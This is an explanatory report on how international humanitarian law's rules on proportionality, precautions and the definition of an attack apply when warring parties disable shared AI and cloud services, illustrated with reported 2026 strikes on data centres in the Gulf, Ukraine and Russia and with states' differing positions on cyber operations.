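# Proportionality and precautions when a warring party disables a shared AI or cloud service

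## Shared AI services and the rules on attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, governs how warring parties fight. Two of its requirements matter most when an attack will harm civilians as well as soldiers. The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rules on precautions require both attacker and defender to take practical steps to limit such harm. States put both requirements into a treaty in 1977, when targets shared by soldiers and civilians were typically bridges, railways or power stations. Today a shared target may be a data centre, because armed forces rent computing from the same commercial cloud companies as hospitals, emergency services and shippers, and increasingly use the same AI models. In March 2026 Iranian drone strikes damaged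 three Amazon data centres in the Gulf.

Whether a warring party may lawfully disable a shared AI service depends a good deal on how the service works. A bomb, a severed cable and a cancelled password can each cut an army unit off from an AI model, but they affect the model's other users very differently.

### What happens to a request

A general-purpose AI model is a program that customers can use for almost any task involving text or images, from summarising a patient's file to translating an intercepted phone call. Its core is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that the developer fixed during training.

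A doctor who wants a summary of a patient's history types the question into an application, usually the hospital's own records program. The application gathers the relevant pages and sends them with the question to the provider's interface, an internet address that accepts requests from other programs. The interface checks the hospital's account and passes the request to a server whose chips hold a copy of the model's weights in memory. The chips compute an answer, which returns by the same route. When an intelligence officer at an army headquarters asks for a translation, the request goes through the same steps and may use the same weights.

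The servers sit in a data centre that needs electricity, cooling (the chips turn nearly all their power into heat) and fibre-optic cables to the outside. If any of these fails, the request fails. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes large data centres as often the size of small cities, difficult to hide and very expensive to protect. Their operators plan for natural disasters but not for military attack. Armies still use them because only commercial cloud companies can currently handle computing on the scale that military AI needs.

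Different companies often own different layers of an AI service. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) lists three routes to Anthropic's Claude models, which are Anthropic's own interface, Amazon's Bedrock service and Google's Vertex AI. Bedrock runs each outside company's models inside Amazon's cloud, in an account that the company cannot enter, and does not pass customers' requests on to it, according to the Amazon Web Services (AWS) page *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. A developer may therefore have little idea which hospitals or army units use its model through Amazon, and an enemy planner will usually know even less.

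### Tenants, regions and failover

Cloud companies rent the same machines at once to many customers, called tenants, and use software to keep their data apart. Because the chips are expensive, a server commonly works on several tenants' requests at the same time. Lockwood, a researcher who publishes notes on AI companies' computing, records that Anthropic keeps a conversation on one server to reuse earlier computation and sets aside pools of chips for very long requests. Neither practice separates customers by who they are, so a long patient file and a long interrogation transcript could end up in the same pool.

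Providers group their data centres into regions, each a cluster of sites in one area that can keep running when another region goes down. A popular model runs in many regions at once, since copying its weights costs very little compared with training them. The copies can also run on different types of chip. Anthropic says it runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google under "strict equivalence standards" (InfoQ, 2025).

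Providers spread a model across several sites because no single site could meet the demand and because distance adds latency, the delay while data travels. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026, treats latency as the key obstacle to using AI in highly time-sensitive operations, so armies try to bring computing close to the fighting. Privacy rules are another reason. Defra's *Amazon Bedrock*, guidance from the British environment department, notes that customers can keep their processing in London and that data stays in the region they choose.

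That last feature complicates failover, which means moving work to another site when one fails. A copy of the general model is probably already running elsewhere, but the tenant's own material is harder to replace. According to AWS's *Copy a customized or shared model to use in a Region*, a model that a customer has adapted is available only in the region that created it until the customer copies it. The hospital's records need a second copy as well. The application must be able to switch to the new address, the second region must have spare chips when every other tenant may be asking for them, and the law must allow patient data to be moved there. A hospital that has arranged all this might barely notice the loss of a region, while another hospital on the same servers could be without the service until engineers rebuild it.

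Redundancy can reduce both the harm to civilians and the attacker's military advantage, which the proportionality rule weighs against each other. According to Just Security, destroying one data centre achieves little if an army stores its data in several. Disabling the advanced chips that run the army's AI could achieve much more.

### Ways to disable a service

An enemy that wants to deprive an army of its model can go after almost any layer.

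- It can bomb the building. Every tenant whose work runs there loses it together, and the damage spreads past the point of impact. In the Emirates, as Just Security recounts, fire and power failures followed the drones, and the firefighting did further harm.
- It can cut the power supply or the cables. The servers may survive intact, and service returns when someone repairs the line. But a substation or a cable route usually serves homes and businesses that have nothing to do with the data centre.
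- It can shut the service down with a cyber operation, for example by erasing the software that runs the servers, locking out the operators or flooding the interface with traffic. Lawyers call the result loss of functionality: a system stops working although nothing in it is physically broken. ICRC's *The Principle of Proportionality*, a 2023 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that such effects may spread more widely than those of a physical strike, because networks are so interconnected.
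- It can corrupt the model, by altering the weights or the software around them so that answers come back wrong. Accidents give some idea of what this would be like. Three bugs degraded Claude's responses in August and early September 2025, and InfoQ reports that one of them affected requests to the Claude Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks. The service stayed up throughout. A hospital in that position has no reason to fail over, because nothing appears to have failed.
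- It can block one customer. Microsoft did this in autumn 2025, when it cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, which had reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud and run an OpenAI model there. That was a supplier's decision about its own client. An enemy would have to break into the provider's systems, or take over the army's account, to do the same.

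Only the last method selects users by identity. The others select them by building, cable or software, which in a shared service rarely separates soldiers from civilians.

### The rules in order

The main treaty is the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), or Additional Protocol I. Customary law also binds states, with or without a treaty, because states generally follow its rules and accept them as law. *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) presents the results of a large ICRC survey of that practice as a numbered list of rules. The treaty rules and customary rules match closely.

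| Question | Additional Protocol I | Customary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Is the act an attack? | Article 49 | no separate rule |
| Is the target a military objective? | Articles 48 and 52 | 7–10 |
| Is the attack indiscriminate? | Article 51(4) and (5)(a) | 11–13 |
| Would civilian harm be excessive? | Article 51(5)(b) | 14 |
| What must the attacker do? | Article 57 | 15–21 |
| What must the defender do? | Article 58 | 22–24 |

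Under the basic rule in Article 48, the parties must distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and "direct their operations only against military objectives". Most of the detailed rules apply only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". The definition applies wherever the attack takes place. States disagree over whether it covers an operation that switches a system off without breaking anything.

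Article 52 sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its "nature, location, purpose or use", and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object. "Dual-use object" is an everyday label for something with both military and civilian uses, and it has no legal effect of its own. If there is doubt about whether an object that normally serves civilian purposes, such as a school or a house, is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Henckaerts' list has no separate rule for doubt, although Just Security describes a presumption of civilian status as the prevailing view.

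Article 51 protects civilians themselves by prohibiting attacks directed at them and indiscriminate attacks. Indiscriminate attacks include those not aimed at a specific military objective and those using means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. A computer worm that escapes its makers' control would probably be an example of the second kind.

The same article contains the proportionality rule, which treats a disproportionate attack as another kind of indiscriminate attack. An attack is unlawful if it may be expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries, property damage or a combination of these that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this civilian harm incidental harm. The words "expected" and "anticipated" make the rule a test of the attacker's forecast, so a bad outcome does not by itself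 prove a breach, and a good one does not excuse a reckless decision. The treaty gives little guidance on how to compare patient deaths with disrupted intelligence work, and Henckaerts found widespread support for the principle but no further guidance on striking the balance.

Article 57 sets out how those who plan or decide on an attack must apply these limits. They must do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and call off the attack if that harm would be excessive. They must give "effective advance warning" of attacks that may affect civilians, "unless circumstances do not permit". Where several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. The article's opening words apply more broadly, requiring "constant care" to spare civilians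 in military operations, not only in attacks.

Article 58 sets out the defender's duties, known as passive precautions. Each party must, "to the maximum extent feasible", try to move civilians and civilian objects under its control away from military objectives, avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas, and take any other necessary precautions. The Protocol does not define "feasible". Algeria declared on joining that it reads the word in light of the circumstances, information and means available at the time, and Austria likewise treats the information a commander actually had as decisive.

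Hospitals have further protection under customary Rule 28, which requires all parties to respect medical units that work exclusively for medical purposes, unless someone uses them to harm the enemy. A commercial data centre that also hosts banks and an army is not such a unit, even if the hospitals that depend on it are.

### Who is bound

A treaty binds the states that join it. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, a government record of the parties, lists ratifications by Russia in 1989 and Ukraine in 1990. The United States and Iran signed in December 1977 but never ratified, and Israel is not listed. The United Arab Emirates and Bahrain joined in the 1980s, but because Iran did not, Just Security applies customary law to the Iranian strikes on their territory.

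The difference is small for most purposes. As Henckaerts stresses, customary rules bind every state regardless of ratification. Nearly all the targeting rules apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states, though the list marks Rules 21, 23 and 24 as "arguably" applying in civil wars. Just Security cites the US Department of Defense's Law of War Manual in support of the same core duties.

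The rules on attack are the same for both sides, whoever started the war. The preamble of Additional Protocol I excludes any distinction based on the origin of the conflict or the causes the parties claim to serve. A separate body of law, the *jus ad bellum*, governs whether a state may go to war. A country defending itself against invasion owes the invader's civilians the same care that the invader owes the defender's civilians. Under Article 51(8), one side's use of civilians as a shield does not release the other side from its duties towards them.

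### A region with 60 hospitals

Suppose a country at war has a single cloud region, made up of three data centres on the edge of its capital and owned by a foreign company. One general-purpose model runs there. Sixty hospitals use it to summarise emergency patients' records, check prescriptions and sort incoming messages by urgency. The army's intelligence staff use the same model to translate intercepted radio traffic and to draw up lists of possible targets from drone reports. The hospitals and the army share the same interface and servers.

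Forty of the sixty hospitals have arranged failover to a region abroad. The intelligence staff use a version of the model that they adapted themselves and never copied elsewhere. The enemy knows from a published contract that the army is a tenant, but not which of the three buildings handles the army's work or how many hospitals could switch to another region. It has drones that can reach all three sites, and a cyber unit that might, with a few more weeks, be able to lock the army's account without affecting the others.

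## Attacks on data centres in 2026

Armed forces rarely attacked data centres before 2026, though Microsoft reported that Ukrainian government data centres were among the first targets of Russia's cruise missiles in 2022. Most of the data centres attacked in 2026 were commercial. The Intercept, an American news outlet, calls Iran's strikes in March the first deliberate attack on private companies' data centres. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), a post by the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), a British charity, gives a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October, and more followed.

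Information about damage comes mainly from the companies that own the sites, and the attackers are the main source on motive. Both have reasons to present events in their own favour. There is almost no independent evidence of whose work was running in a particular building, so claims about military use mostly depend on one party's account.

### The Gulf

Iran launched drones at Amazon's data centres on 1 March, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Amazon said that drones directly struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that one landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). It warned that recovery would be "prolonged" and advised customers to move their work out of its Middle East regions.

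According to SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, the businesses that lost service included the delivery and taxi platform Careem, the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay, and Snowflake, which sells data software to other firms. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the physical damage as moderate and the disruption as extensive, reaching from banking to consumer services.

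SMEX records further Iranian attacks on Amazon's Bahrain sites in March and April. Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, separate groups of buildings meant to keep a single accident from stopping the whole region. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, and the whole region went offline.

On 15 September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced that it could not recover resources and data "hosted exclusively" in one of the three zones of its Emirates region. Engineers were still working on the other two zones and the infrastructure they share. Amazon also could not recover anything that existed only in its Bahrain region, because the damage across several zones was more than its redundancy could handle. It promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

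Customers with a copy of their data elsewhere were better off. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, quotes Amazon as saying that most customers had restarted in other regions, from backups or from data they could still reach. Amazon did not give a figure or describe the customers who had no copy.

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which claimed the strikes, said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Iranian state television gave a reason specific to the data centres, saying the aim was to highlight their role in "supporting the enemy's military and intelligence activities".

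On 11 March the Tasnim news agency, which is close to the Iranian authorities, published a list of about 30 more sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. It called the sites "enemy technology infrastructure". According to a Euronews report that SMEX cites, most were on the list because they helped develop AI or coordinated cloud services across the region.

Amazon works for the US military and offers cloud regions reserved for the Pentagon at undisclosed locations. But The Intercept found it unclear whether the Gulf data centres did military work, civilian work or both, and could not establish that the strikes had hindered American, Israeli or Gulf forces. It also mentions reports that US forces used Anthropic's Claude to speed up their air strikes on Iran, but gives no indication of which data centres handled those requests. Amazon itself may not know what work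 the buildings did. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer at the Asser Institute in The Hague, told The Intercept that cloud infrastructure is often opaque "even to providers themselves".

### Tehran

The evidence on strikes against Iranian data centres is thinner. SMEX cites civil society reports that US and Israeli forces hit at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard. CSIS describes a strike on 11 March on a data centre that was linked to the state-owned Bank Sepah and held salary data. The two descriptions may refer to the same building.

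SMEX does not name the sites, quote a reason from either government, or give figures for lost services or repairs. The date of the Bank Sepah strike may help to explain Iran's behaviour, because on the same day Tasnim published its list of American technology sites and warned that the conflict was turning into an "infrastructure war".

### Ukraine

Russian forces began hitting Ukrainian data centres and telecoms sites in September. *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026) counts at least six damaged data centres by the end of that month. Ukrainian officials said an attack on 23 September cut fixed-line internet to about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

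Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two strikes, a day apart, that had very different results for users. On 25 September Russian forces damaged a data centre run by the telecoms company Datagroup in a Kyiv office building, but Datagroup said all its services kept running from backup sites. On 26 September they hit Cosmonova's data centre in another office building. The data centre had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air.

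On 19 October, a ballistic missile destroyed all the equipment at one of Datagroup's sites. The company said it could never reopen the site but was still serving clients from elsewhere. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian missile strike permanently shuts down Datagroup data center* (2026) also lists what other operators in Kyiv had lost by then.

| Operator or site | Reported damage | Reported effect on users |
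|---|---|---|
| Datagroup, 25 September | Site damaged | Services moved to backup sites |
| Datagroup, 19 October | Total loss of the site | Services continued from backup sites |
| Cosmonova | Site out of operation | Extensive network disruption, television channels off the air |
| Crazy Network | Central traffic exchange hit | Subscribers in Vinnytsia, Kyiv and Khmelnytskyi lost internet access |
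| A partner of the video service Megogo | Site hit | Main television signal and broadcasts disrupted |
| Kolo.TV | Equipment hit | The channel Novyny.LIVE stopped broadcasting |
| CityHost | Hosting hardware destroyed | Not given |
| MiroHost | Building with its infrastructure destroyed | Not given |

The damage to a building did not reliably indicate how much service users lost. The missile of 19 October did as much physical damage as any strike on the list, but Datagroup says its clients kept their services. Datagroup has an interest in reassuring its clients, and The New Voice of Ukraine does not report an independent measurement of how well the backups worked. The hit on Crazy Network's exchange, through which its subscribers' traffic passes, cut off people in three cities.

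Russia's Defence Ministry explained the campaign on 26 September by saying that the centres handled and passed on "intelligence data" for Ukraine's military. A day later it posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox" and the comment "Mandatory!". The 26 September statement, as Meduza quotes it, refers to data centres in general and does not link any of them to a military user. Some Ukrainian military traffic probably passes through commercial networks in Kyiv, but that would not show that the army used Cosmonova or a web-hosting firm such as CityHost.

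The ministry was no more specific in October. Xinhua's *Russia strikes multiple Ukrainian energy facilities, data center overnight* (2026) reports that on the 14th the ministry said its forces had hit several power stations and the data centre of Ukrsibbank, a bank. It gave one justification for all of them, saying they had links to Ukraine's military infrastructure and supplied electricity to military and arms-industry sites. The claim about electricity makes sense for the power stations but not for the bank's data centre, which leaves only the general claim of a military link to justify hitting it.

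The effect of losing a data centre can be hard to isolate, as it was that night. President Volodymyr Zelensky said the attack involved 39 ballistic missiles and more than 120 drones, damaged 26 facilities in the power system and left at least 600,000 people without electricity. A customer who could not reach the bank the next morning might have been cut off by the loss of the bank's servers, a power cut at home, or both.

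Ukrainian officials and businesses describe Russia's motive differently. Foreign Minister Andrii Sybiha said Moscow wanted to cut the internet networks that carry air-raid alerts. Oleksandr Olshanskyi, the founder of MiroHost, thought the aim was to disrupt business and spread panic. These are also claims about the other side's intent. The New Voice of Ukraine gives no example of an alert that failed to arrive. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to the president, said in September that such strikes could not cut Ukraine off from the internet completely.

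The strikes continued into December. Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Center Providing Services to Ukrainian Forces* (2026), a Russian state media report from 7 December, relays the ministry's claim to have hit a data centre in Kharkiv owned by the telecoms company Ukrtelecom. This time the ministry named a site and a use, but the claim that the centre provided communications services to the Ukrainian armed forces is still the attacker's own.

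Suspected sabotage has also occurred outside the war zones. On 18 October someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, Lithuania, and there were claims that Russia had commissioned the attempt. CEOBS thinks the more likely target was equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service.

### Russia

Ukraine struck Russian data centres in October, in what Kyiv described as retaliation for Russia's attacks on similar targets (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*). The strikes mainly affected Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, which runs the country's best-known search engine, taxis, payments, a cloud business and an AI assistant. *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, gives the dates of five strikes in eleven days.

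| Date in October | Site | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Yandex, Sasovo, Ryazan region | Operations "completely halted" |
| 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | Part of the infrastructure disabled |
| 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | Whole site offline |
| 14 | Sberbank's data centre and AI hub, Balakovo, Saratov region | Little disclosed |
| 18 | Data centre serving the social network VKontakte, St Petersburg | Little disclosed |

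Yandex supplied the descriptions of its three sites. Sberbank is Russia's biggest bank, and CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) indicates how important its Balakovo site was. Sberbank and VKontakte have said little about the damage.

The first strike, at Sasovo, is the hardest to interpret because the data centre there sits inside a machine-tool factory that Britain has had under sanctions since 2024 for its involvement with Russia's defence sector. Antoniuk, writing on the day of the strike, notes that the target could have been the data centre, the factory or both, and that Ukraine's military had not commented. Yandex at first acknowledged only a power outage. NetBlocks, which monitors internet traffic, measured connectivity on Yandex's network at about 70 percent of normal.

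The company said it had moved Sasovo's work to its other centres, though customers might be unable to create new resources. Its emergency drills had assumed the loss of one data centre, but by 11 October it had lost all or part of three. Most reports say it had six in total (Antoniuk says five). The sites meant to take over from Sasovo were also under attack. Russian law requires companies to store data inside the country, which ruled out much of the protection Ukraine gained by keeping critical data on servers in allied states.

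Ordinary users quickly noticed the disruption. The Associated Press reported lasting problems with banking, online shopping, location services and ride-hailing, as well as with Yandex's voice assistant Alisa and several AI chatbots. Arbitration courts, which hear commercial disputes in Russia, reportedly cancelled or postponed sessions and lost access to databases. Antoniuk also lists a regional newspaper's website and Yandex's file storage among the affected services. *How Ukraine's Strikes On Data Centers Disrupted Taxis, Shopping, And Business*, from the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), adds that the disruption reached other countries where Yandex operates. A strike on a data centre can therefore cut off services to civilians in a country that has no part in the war.

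It is less clear how seriously this affected a typical person. The Moscow Times' *From Banking to Taxis, Ukraine’s Data Center Strikes Disrupt Everyday Life* (2026) concludes that for many Russians it mostly meant temporary inconvenience. One Moscow journalist could not log in to Yandex Pay, which was still charging him for a music subscription that had stopped working, but he could pay for most things with another bank's card. People without a second card and small firms that sold only online presumably had more trouble.

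Most services were back by 11 November, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). The article says the sites hit in October held roughly 11 percent of Russia's data centre capacity. That figure comes from a report of 12 October, when Ukraine had hit only the Yandex sites, so the share may be higher with Sberbank and VKontakte included.

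Rebuilding will take much longer than restoring services did. The newspaper Kommersant cited expert estimates that replacing Yandex's damaged equipment would take about six months. Most experts in the Associated Press story expected months if not years, as did those in Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026). Yandex withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

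Yandex was more precise than Amazon about lost data. On 10 November it said engineers had restored access to 97.16 percent of customer data in its cloud. The remaining 2.84 percent was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the affected customers had no backups on the platform. Customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes and tens of millions of files.

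Meduza's wording suggests that these percentages are shares of everything in Yandex Cloud, while The Moscow Times describes them as shares of the data that the strikes affected, which would make the absolute loss smaller. Both count data rather than customers, so a company that kept its only copy in Sasovo may have lost everything it had there while adding very little to a national percentage.

The strikes also directly affected AI development. Sasovo housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the activist group Internet Protection Society, said the damage "sets Russia far behind in the AI race". That probably overstates the setback, at least for Yandex, which later moved all three supercomputers to a new location, so some of the hardware must have survived.

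In the explanations that Benson and Xinhua report, Ukraine does not mention Russian military use of the Yandex sites. By contrast, Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reports that on 9 October Ukraine's General Staff announced hits on a research institute for missile launch complexes, a missile facility and a plant that makes components of cruise missile fuel. The news about Kaluga came from Fire Point, the company that made the drones. It said it had disabled several modules of Yandex's largest data centre and gave the site's design capacity as 63 megawatts. Russian forces may well use Yandex's cloud or its AI models, but Kyiv's stated reason was retaliation, and Benson describes the strikes as part of a wider effort to weaken the Russian economy.

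### Casualties, hospitals and ambulances

There are few reports of deaths or injuries at the data centres themselves. Antoniuk records no injuries at Sasovo, and Datagroup said the missile of 19 October harmed none of its staff. Some nearby strikes were deadlier. On 28 September a fire in a building of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences, close to a Ukrtelecom office, killed one person and injured three, according to Kyiv's mayor. The same day a drone hit an office building in Dnipro and caused casualties, but the regional administration did not say which companies worked there. It is unclear whether a data centre was the target in either case.

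Fires at data centres also pose a risk to people living nearby. The sites are often close to large populations, and CEOBS warns that hardly anyone has studied the pollution these fires release.

Hospitals are a bigger gap in the evidence. SMEX, The New Voice of Ukraine and the Associated Press list services lost in the Gulf, Kyiv and Russia respectively, and none of them lists a hospital or ambulance service. SMEX warns that hospitals could lose patient records, give the wrong medication or miss surgeries, with possibly fatal results, but it does not describe a case from March or April.

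None of these accounts documents a patient harmed by the 2026 strikes, but that is only weak evidence that nobody was. Reporters heard first about the services that millions of people use on their phones. Amazon and Yandex have not published lists of the customers whose systems stopped, and in Kyiv the same attacks often cut the electricity too. If a doctor made a wrong decision because a record was missing, the hospital would most likely discover it months later in its own review, if at all.

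## When disabling a service counts as an attack

The drone and missile strikes on data centres in the Gulf, Ukraine and Russia in 2026 were attacks in the legal sense, so the proportionality rule, which prohibits excessive civilian harm, applied to them. Shutting down a data centre through its software may not be an attack. If it is not, the rule does not apply, however many people lose access to their email or bank accounts.

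### Why a missile strike qualifies

An attack under Article 49 requires violence in either the means or the effects, according to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a reference page from CCDCOE, the NATO-linked cyber defence centre in Tallinn. A missile that blows up a server hall is violent in both. Malware that makes a turbine tear itself apart uses no explosive, but lawyers widely accept that it is also an attack because its effects are violent.

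The label does not imply a breach of the law. Violence against civilians counts as much as violence against soldiers, so at this step it made no difference whether Amazon's buildings had any military use. Nor did the intended target of the drone in Bahrain matter. Just Security could not tell whether it narrowly missed the data centre or damaged it during a strike on something else, but either would be an attack. (The UN Charter's term "armed attack" is a separate one, and concerns a state's right to use force in self-defence.)

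The label matters because the treaty frames its key targeting rules as limits on attacks, as Schmitt points out in *Wired Warfare 3.0* (2019).

### Operations that break nothing

Few known cyber operations have caused physical harm. Lost services and economic damage are far more common, according to *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a July 2026 UNIDIR study by Biggio and Kastelic. States agree that an operation is an attack if the planner should expect it to kill or injure people or to damage or destroy objects. They disagree about whether an operation that only makes a system stop working is also an attack.

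Under the restrictive reading, an attack requires physical harm, so disabling a service without causing any is not an attack. Under the expansive reading, loss of functionality is enough. CCDCOE has collected statements from 20 states on this question, some much clearer than others.

| State | What makes a cyber operation an attack | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Israel (2020) | Physical harm; "mere loss or impairment of functionality" is insufficient | Restrictive |
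| Denmark (2023) | "effects akin to those of a kinetic attack" | Restrictive |
| United Kingdom (2021) | "the same or similar effects to kinetic action" | Restrictive |
| France (2019) | Systems "no longer provide the service for which they were implemented" | Expansive |
| Germany (2021) | "harmful effects on communication, information or other electronic systems" | Expansive |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Disabling a system, "temporary or permanent, reversible or not" | Expansive |
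| Ireland (2023) | Includes expected "loss of functionality to networks or electronic systems" | Expansive |
| United States (2016) | Depends on several factors, including "kinetic or non-kinetic effects" | Undecided |
| Brazil (2021) | The definition is among issues that "deserve further reflection" | Undecided |

"Kinetic" is the military word for physical force.

Israel has argued in the most detail that an operation must involve physical damage to count as an attack. In a 2020 speech on UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal, Roy Schöndorf of the Ministry of Justice said that states had required physical damage ever since the term entered the law, which was why they had never regarded economic sanctions, seizure of property or certain types of electronic warfare as attacks, though all can be very disruptive. He added that physical damage is a technical fact that does not depend on how the other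 side chooses to deal with the loss.

France counts a temporary or reversible shutdown as an attack only if the adversary has to do something to restore the system, such as repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. An operation against a cloud region might then be an attack if engineers had to rebuild the servers by hand, but not if the servers restarted by themselves. This is a weakness in the test, because the attacker may have no way of knowing which will happen.

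The argument for the broad reading rests mainly on the law's purpose. Ireland says that otherwise the essential rules might not cover an operation that stops a civilian electricity, banking or communications network from working properly. The ICRC takes the same view, and concluded in 2015 that an operation designed to disable a computer or network is an attack, whatever means it uses. The Protocol's text gives this reading some support, since Article 52 mentions neutralising a target alongside destroying or capturing it. But Article 52 defines lawful targets, and the proportionality rule refers only to death, injury and damage. Schmitt takes such wording as a sign that the drafters were thinking of physical effects.

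Supporters of the expansive reading also exclude some operations. Germany and Costa Rica say that breaking into a network and copying data is not an attack, so stealing a model's weights would not be one under either reading. France excludes flooding an enemy propaganda website with traffic, which it compares to jamming a radio broadcast.

Independent legal experts have not settled the matter either. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), whose general editor was Schmitt, is an influential but non-binding study of the law on cyber operations. Most of its experts accepted that lost functionality amounts to damage if restoring it requires replacing physical parts. Some would go no further, others would include cases where the victim must reinstall the operating system or particular data the system needs to do its job, and some thought it enough that the system no longer works as designed. Most saw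 no legal basis yet for treating the loss of all email in a country as an attack. All agreed that mere inconvenience does not count as an attack, though the ICRC has pointed out that the term is undefined and not used in IHL.

Under both readings, a shutdown is an attack when a planner should expect it to kill someone. Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States all count foreseeable indirect harm. CCDCOE gives the example of a cyber operation on a power network that cuts off a hospital and kills patients in intensive care. Israel also counts indirect harm if the link between act and harm is close enough. In its example, an operation that cuts the electricity at a military airfield may be an attack if the planner expects an aircraft to crash as a result.

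A planner who follows the restrictive reading therefore has to find out how hospitals would cope without the AI service. In the imagined region with 60 hospitals, 20 have no failover. Under this reading, if patients there would probably die without the service, shutting it down is an attack and the proportionality rule applies. If doctors could manage with paper notes and a telephone, it is not an attack, and the planner need not weigh the postponed appointments and lost working hours. A planner who follows the expansive reading has to assess proportionality in both cases, although which of those losses count is a separate dispute.

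### How states divide

Biggio and Kastelic report that by the end of 2025, 36 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, and 32 of these covered IHL. Only 24 mentioned the notion of attack. Twelve took the expansive view, six took the restrictive view, and six did not elaborate or said the question needed more thought.

That is a majority of two to one among the states that have taken a side, but 18 states are too few to settle a rule of customary law. Iran, Russia and Ukraine are not among the 20 states in CCDCOE's collection. The count also depends on who classifies the states. New Zealand refers to "physical damage, including loss of functionality, equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". CCDCOE lists it with the states that accept loss of functionality, but Biggio and Kastelic place it on the restrictive side because they think the phrase refers to permanent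 and irreversible loss.

They also tested both readings on an invented case. Soldiers plan to send data-wiping malware into the control system of a power grid that supplies two data centres. One centre runs weapon simulations and other software for the enemy's armed forces. The other hosts civilian applications and stores social security records.

In the first version, the soldiers expect the malware to cause electrical failures and fires in both centres. That is an attack under either reading, so they must assess proportionality. They must count the damage to the buildings, servers and networks, and also the lost civilian records if data is an object in the legal sense.

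In the second version, the malware deletes the data but causes no physical damage. Under the restrictive reading this is not an attack, so the soldiers have no duty to weigh the loss of the social security records against the military gain. Under the expansive reading it is an attack, so the soldiers must take account of the civilian records. If the malware spread uncontrollably through both military and civilian data, the attack would be indiscriminate.

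The second version shows how much the answer can depend on a definition, but it combines two disputes. A state could accept that loss of functionality is enough for an attack and still deny that data is an object. The invented case also does not cover a shutdown that leaves every file intact, which may be the more likely result when an enemy locks a provider out of its own servers.

Governments are still discussing the question. Zhou (2026), in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, describes talks on information and communications technology (ICT) that Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico, Switzerland and the ICRC co-lead. They published a first draft on 1 April. In *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026), a working paper from July, the ICRC calls on states to discuss further what limits IHL places on operations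 that cause no physical damage. *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (ICRC, 2026) reports that states issued practical guidance on IHL in November. But the guidance does not amend Article 49, and a state that counts an operation as an attack only if it causes physical damage can continue to do so.

### Data and model weights as objects

If data is an object, deleting a file damages an object and is therefore an attack, even for states that say an attack requires damage. Otherwise, whether the deletion is an attack depends on its consequences.

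Biggio and Kastelic found that only 11 states had addressed whether data is an object. Seven consider it one, two do not, and two want further study. CCDCOE's *Scenario 12* lists Finland, Germany, Norway and Romania among the states that consider data an object, and Denmark, Chile and Israel among those that do not. Israel says that "only tangible things can constitute objects", and most of the Tallinn experts took the same view. They relied partly on the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which describes an object as something visible and tangible.

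The Tallinn minority replied that if data is not an "object", an army could wipe out a country's tax records and bank accounts without breaking the rules on attack. Another argument for treating data as an object is that IHL has never used the word in quite its ordinary sense, because it also covers places and animals.

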